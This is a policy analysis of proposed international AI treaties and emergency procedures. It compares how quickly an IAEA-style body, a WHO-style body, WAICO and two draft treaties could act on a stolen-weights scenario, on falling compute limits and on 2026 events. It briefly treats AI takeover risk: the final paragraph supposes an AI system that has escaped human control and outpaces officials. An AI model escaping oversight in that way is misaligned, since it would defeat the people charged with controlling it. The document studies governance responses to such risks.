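Other proposals describe what an agency would do in more detail than how governments would convene it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out five phases towards an International AI Agency. National AI institutes would first evaluate new models and build a network for sharing information. Governments would then agree on safeguards through the AI summits, begin monitoring compliance and finally try out audits of data centres. None of the phases includes a procedure for urgent meetings.

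*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broad treaty with separate protocols for particular problems. A protocol on public safety could create a council for key political decisions, a scientific commission, an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, a joint laboratory and a way to settle disputes. The list of these bodies doesn't include how often they would meet, the threshold for convening them or any emergency powers. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, November 2026) argues that governments can constrain the development of advanced AI in ways that inspectors and independent auditors can verify. Better verification would mainly shorten the time it takes to detect violations.

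There is a good reason to leave procedure blank for now, since governments have not agreed that they want such an agency and a debate over notice periods would seem premature. But the phrase "IAEA for AI" suggests an organisation that can respond quickly, and the IAEA can convene quickly largely because of a few lines in its Board's rules.

### Whether one official should act first

The 30-day power goes further than any power in the drafts' main models. The heads of the IAEA and the OPCW can report a danger and call a council meeting, but neither can change a binding limit alone, even temporarily. The drafters' notes cite no precedent for it. The closest is probably the WHO Director-General's power to declare an emergency and issue temporary recommendations, which are not binding on governments.

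The drafters justify the power on grounds of speed and expertise. A new training method could spread online within hours, while delegates might need days to understand why it mattered. The drafters also doubt that diplomats would settle technical questions well. A mistake would usually be easy to reverse, since a developer that had to stop a training run could resume it a month later. Because the change expires, those who want to keep it have to justify it.

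The objection is that one person could halt projects worth billions of dollars or turn lawful research into a banned activity overnight. The drafts require governments to punish banned research, so scientists could face penalties under a rule that no council had approved. The drafters concede that world leaders may hesitate to delegate so much power to technical experts. Leaders have another reason to hesitate, since organisations often keep the powers they gain in a crisis, according to Kreuder-Sonnen's work on emergency powers.

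The expiry date is also weaker than it appears, because nothing in either draft stops the Director-General from issuing the same change again on the 31st day. The drafts don't require the Director-General to give written reasons or notify the Council by a set time. They also don't prevent the Director-General from using the power to loosen the rules, although it would be hard to argue that a limit was so strict that keeping it posed a security risk.

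Some of the agency's other powers have no expiry date. If monitoring reveals worrying behaviour, it can pause a training run, or a whole class of them, until it considers them safe. It can also require operators to switch off AI hardware that it can't adequately verify. The November version lets the United States and China veto such decisions, but under the September draft they could last indefinitely unless the Council intervened. These powers may therefore be a greater concern than the 30-day power that some critics focus on.

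Scher and colleagues respond to the broader charge that their agreement could enable authoritarian rule. They argue that without it, one to ten people might control superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more. They may be right, but that is a reason to have an agreement, and it doesn't settle how much freedom the agreement's chief official should have.

The drafters suggest one compromise: using different procedures for different definitions, depending on how much is at stake and how quickly the technology might change. The Director-General might then lower a computing limit alone but need the Council's approval to ban a field of research. A simpler safeguard would be to require the Council to meet within a week of every emergency change or pause, and to bar the Director-General from repeating a lapsed measure without new evidence. The Director-General could still act within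 hours, and the treaty would then specify when the Council has to meet.

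## An AI emergency under existing and proposed rules

Some AI events in 2026 began and ended within three weeks, too quickly for most governments' regular meetings to be involved. One government department or a small team of specialists dealt with them. A theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, would be harder to contain because copies could soon be in many countries.

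### How fast AI events move

On Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter about its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to them, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

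The department later let Anthropic reopen access for some trusted American organisations, and by 30 June it had lifted the controls (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Global access returned on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The episode lasted 19 days. The IAEA Board's June session was due to close on the day of the order, and its next regular meeting was due on 7 September.

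The order took effect quickly because one department could issue it and one company controlled the models. No other agency reviewed it, and a senior Commerce official told Congress that the law required no such review, according to S&P Global (2026). The government did not publish the letter, so outsiders could not easily judge whether the danger justified the order.

The second case involved HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that could withstand quantum computers. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. An AI model working with one researcher had found the attack in 60 hours, less than the 72 hours' notice for an IAEA Board meeting. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, according to The Hacker News (2026).

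The designers had more than one day to respond, because they had helped to verify the attack before publication. HAWK was also not yet in use. If banks had relied on it, replacing it in their systems could have taken years.

AI companies may soon slow some of these events deliberately. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive. The number of such waits that fit between two annual conferences is:

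365 / 90 = 4.1 and 365 / 60 = 6.1

A company could therefore complete four to six waits before governments met again, and 12 to 18 between review conferences held every three years. These are upper limits, because training each model might take longer than the wait.

Anthropic has also delayed its next model by six weeks, to January 2027. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei called the delay "very substantial". Six weeks is slightly less than the 44-day average wait for a regular IAEA Board meeting.

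### A stolen model

Suppose that at noon on a Saturday a government learns that thieves have stolen the weights of a dangerous AI model and are copying them. The comparison below rests on these assumptions:

- The government reports the theft immediately. It belongs to each organisation and has a seat on the council if there is one.
- The IAEA-style and WHO-style bodies are imaginary AI organisations with the real bodies' procedures. The real IAEA and WHO have no authority over AI models.
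- Both draft treaties are in force, and so is the agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). WAICO has 38 members and no rule on special sessions.
- The company trained the model lawfully before either treaty took effect. The model has a trillion parameters, and each takes up one byte.
- The model can help criminals to break into computer systems, but it is not a superintelligence. The thieves run it without training it further.
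- The thieves are private criminals, and the copies are on servers in several member states.

The weights would take up 1,000 gigabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the time to send a copy is:

(1,000 × 8) / 1 = 8,000 seconds, or 2.2 hours

If everyone with a copy of the model kept sending it to one new person at a time, the number of copies would double every 2.2 hours. One copy at noon would become about 40 by midnight and 1,800 by noon on Sunday. In practice, the number of people who wanted the model would soon limit its spread.

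The table gives the first formal step each organisation could take. For the two councils that vote before acting, the smallest winning vote assumes that only a quorum attends and nobody abstains.

| Rules | Earliest lawful action | Who takes it | Votes needed | Who can block it | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA-style | Resolution urging governments to act: Sunday if the chairman waives the notice period, otherwise Tuesday | Board | Majority of those voting, as few as 13 of 35 members | Half of those voting, or 12 members by staying away | No fixed date |
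| WHO-style | Declaration of an emergency: Saturday if the state concerned agrees, otherwise from Monday | Director-General | None | Nobody, though the state concerned can delay it | No fixed date; recommendations expire after three months |
| WAICO | Decision at the next annual plenary, on average six months away | Council of all members | Consensus or two-thirds of those voting, as few as 18 of 38 members | More than one-third of those voting, or 13 members by staying away | No known rule |
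| September 2025 draft | Lower limit on the size of unmonitored chip clusters: Saturday | Director-General | None for 30 days, then as few as 6 of 15 Council members | Nobody at first; later half of those voting, or six members by staying away | After 30 days unless the Council confirms it |
| US–China draft | Lower limit on the size of unmonitored chip clusters: Saturday | Director-General | None for 30 days, then both governments | Either government, possibly on the first day | After 30 days unless both governments extend it |

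A Saturday deadline is realistic for an official who can act alone. WHO's Director-General declared the 2026 Ebola emergency on a Sunday, and formal recommendations followed five days later. A WHO-style body that met the Saturday deadline and then worked at the same speed would issue its advice on the stolen model on Thursday. It might ask companies to remove copies from their servers, but its advice would not be binding.

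WAICO's members could still warn one another by telephone. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists ensuring that AI is safe among the organisation's aims, so the theft would probably fall within its Council's remit. But the organisation covers only civilian AI, so a government could argue that a model stolen from its armed forces was outside that remit.

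### The wrong emergency power

The two draft treaties allow binding action on the first day, but the Director-General's emergency power covers only training limits, the size of monitored chip clusters and the boundaries of restricted research. It does not include banning the use of a stolen model.

Lowering the cluster limit would be the closest fit, because the stolen model could run on chips that nobody monitors. The US–China draft leaves clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips unmonitored, and Scher and colleagues put their combined memory at 1,280 gigabytes. That is enough to hold the model's 1,000 gigabytes of weights, with some memory left for running the model. Eight chips have only 640 gigabytes, so a limit of eight would force the thieves to use a monitored cluster or compress the model. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights would take 500 gigabytes and fit on eight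 chips, perhaps with some loss of quality.

Governments would also have to find the clusters that the lower limit newly covered. The US–China draft gives them 120 days to locate and register clusters when the treaty first takes effect, but sets no separate deadline after an emergency change. If they needed 120 days again, the change would lapse 90 days before they finished, unless both governments extended it.

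Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments can't feasibly stop people from using models whose weights are already public. They think governments can prevent large modifications, and their draft bans further training of older models above 10²³ FLOP. By their estimate, 16 H100 chips can perform 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days, so thieves could train a stolen model on an unmonitored cluster of that size for 73 days before reaching the limit.

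The Director-General could cut the limit to 10²² FLOP on Saturday, and the thieves would then exceed it after about a week of training. The US–China draft presumes that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and above its limits is trying to build superintelligence, and it allows a government with credible evidence of such an attempt to use force as a last resort. One official's 30-day change could therefore make a military strike lawful under the treaty when it would not have been the day before.

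In this example the thieves only run the model, so neither draft would clearly allow force. *Article XII* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies limits the September draft's protective actions to preventing the development or deployment of superintelligence. A government might claim that a model good at breaking into computers was dangerous enough to qualify. The US–China draft defines superintelligence more narrowly, as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

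### Where the time goes

Almost all of WAICO's delay comes from waiting for its next scheduled meeting. A 72-hour rule like the IAEA Board's would cut the average wait from about 182 days to three. The IAEA-style Board already has that rule, so it would gain little from adding regular meetings.

Under the September draft, the meeting schedule matters only after the Director-General has acted, because the Council then has 30 days to confirm the change. The main risk under the US–China draft is that one of the two governments refuses.

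A veto can cause a delay of any length. If some of the copies were on servers in China, the Chinese government could block an inspection there under the US–China draft. An IAEA-style Board that asked the UN Security Council for binding measures could also face a veto. Both AI treaties also suggest that their councils could refer serious cases to the UN, which would carry the same risk.

This example measures the delay from when a government learns of the theft. If the thieves had taken the weights three weeks before then, detection would add more delay than any of the notice periods. The company might also hesitate to report an embarrassing theft. Amodei favours placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun to do so. Evaluators could spot a theft earlier or press the company to report it, provided their agreements allowed them to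 alert a government.

The United States might not have to go through an international organisation to report an AI incident to China. In his essay, Amodei welcomes steps that the White House took in September 2026 to set up a hotline with China for reporting such incidents. The hotline could shorten the time between detection and action, but it wouldn't warn other governments.

National enforcement would probably take longest. In June, Anthropic could disable its own models within hours, but copies of a stolen model might be on hundreds of servers, and police or regulators in each country would need legal authority to search them. A cooperative hosting company could delete a copy the same day, but the thieves would choose hosts that were unlikely to help.

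Scher and colleagues' draft lists remote switches on AI chips among the possible ways to monitor data centres. The council could use them to disable chips whose use it couldn't verify, which might stop copies in known data centres within minutes of a decision. But Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring mechanisms on chips to take two to five more years to develop, and both governments would have to agree to use the switch.

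### A training limit that must keep falling

A gradual problem tests the same rules differently. The 10²⁴ FLOP limit in both 2025 drafts would have to fall as training methods improved. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the limit that holds capability constant after t days is:

L(t) = 10²⁴ / g^(t/365)

Scher and colleagues use a factor of three, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates about six. The table assumes that progress is steady and continues at the same rate under the treaty.

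| Time since the limit was set | Limit needed with threefold growth | Limit needed with sixfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 9.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 104 days, the longest gap in the IAEA Board's 2026 calendar | 7.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 6.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
| One year | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Three years | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP |

With threefold annual growth, the limit has to fall by 9% in the first 30 days and by 67% in a year. With sixfold growth, it has to fall by 14% and 83%. A council that met every few months could keep up fairly well, but an annual conference could not. After three years of sixfold growth, the ban would have to start below 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring of training begins under the current drafts.

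Uncertainty about the growth rate can matter more than the date of a meeting. If governments assume threefold annual growth when the true rate is sixfold, the limit will be twice as high as it should be after a year. At the true rate, a correct limit would become equally outdated if governments left it unchanged for 141 days. More frequent meetings would help only if researchers could bring better measurements.

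Enforcement would also become harder as the limit fell. Sixteen H100 chips need about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. If the limit fell to a third of that after a year, the same chips could reach it in eight months. If it fell to a sixth, they could reach it in four. To keep the same safety margin, governments would have to monitor clusters of more than five chips in the first case and more than two in the second. At 2025 prices, those chips would cost about $170,000 or $80,000 respectively, which many small companies and university departments could afford.

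A treaty could avoid most of the calendar delay by lowering the limit automatically, for example by 9% a month, unless the council voted to stop. But a schedule based on too high an estimate would ban harmless projects. The drafts also restrict research into more efficient training, and if those restrictions worked, the limit could fall more slowly than the table suggests.

A fixed schedule could not allow for a sudden discovery. After an advance as large as the transformer, the limit would have to fall at once to about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The Director-General's 30-day power is much better suited to this kind of emergency than to a theft of weights.

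### Whether AI will outrun any committee

AI is advancing so much faster than political institutions normally act that Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, a tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another of his kind. The gap in speed would be even greater if a committee had to stop a file from being copied. Even an emergency special session of the UN General Assembly requires 12 hours' notice, enough time for the stolen model to spread to about 40 places.

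Running the model is harder than copying it, though. In this example it needs chips worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, which the thieves would have to buy, rent or break into. Cloud companies could check their customers, and governments could watch large sales of chips. A council that met on Tuesday could still help coordinate these checks. It could do much less if the thieves already had enough chips, or if the model could run on an ordinary laptop.

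No international council had to approve the June export order or the withdrawal of HAWK, so neither shows that a committee would have failed. Both depended on people who already had the authority and knowledge to act. A committee can grant that authority in advance and review its use afterwards. The secrecy of the June order is a good reason to review such orders promptly, especially if an official can restrict companies in many countries at once.

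Waiting periods could give committees more time, but perhaps less than their supporters hope. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested Amodei's proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delayed it by 37. The delays were modest because companies could continue their research with the previous AI model, which was only slightly weaker.

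These figures depend on the forecasting model's assumptions about how AI speeds up its own development. If they are right, 126 extra days would guarantee at least one more regular meeting on the IAEA Board's 2026 calendar, but would give only a 35% chance of an additional annual conference.

A wait in one country would also give its rivals time to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, the average wait for an annual conference. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

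The main disagreement is about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. If it takes a year or two of careful work, national rules and voluntary waits might be enough, and international meetings would matter less. If it takes decades, governments will need an agreement that lasts through many changes of leadership and technology, with a council that can revise it.

The objection is most convincing for an AI system that has already escaped human control and can act faster than any official. None of the five sets of rules would be much use on that Saturday. Scher and colleagues want governments to prevent such systems from being trained, because once one exists, governments would have to control every computer that could run it.
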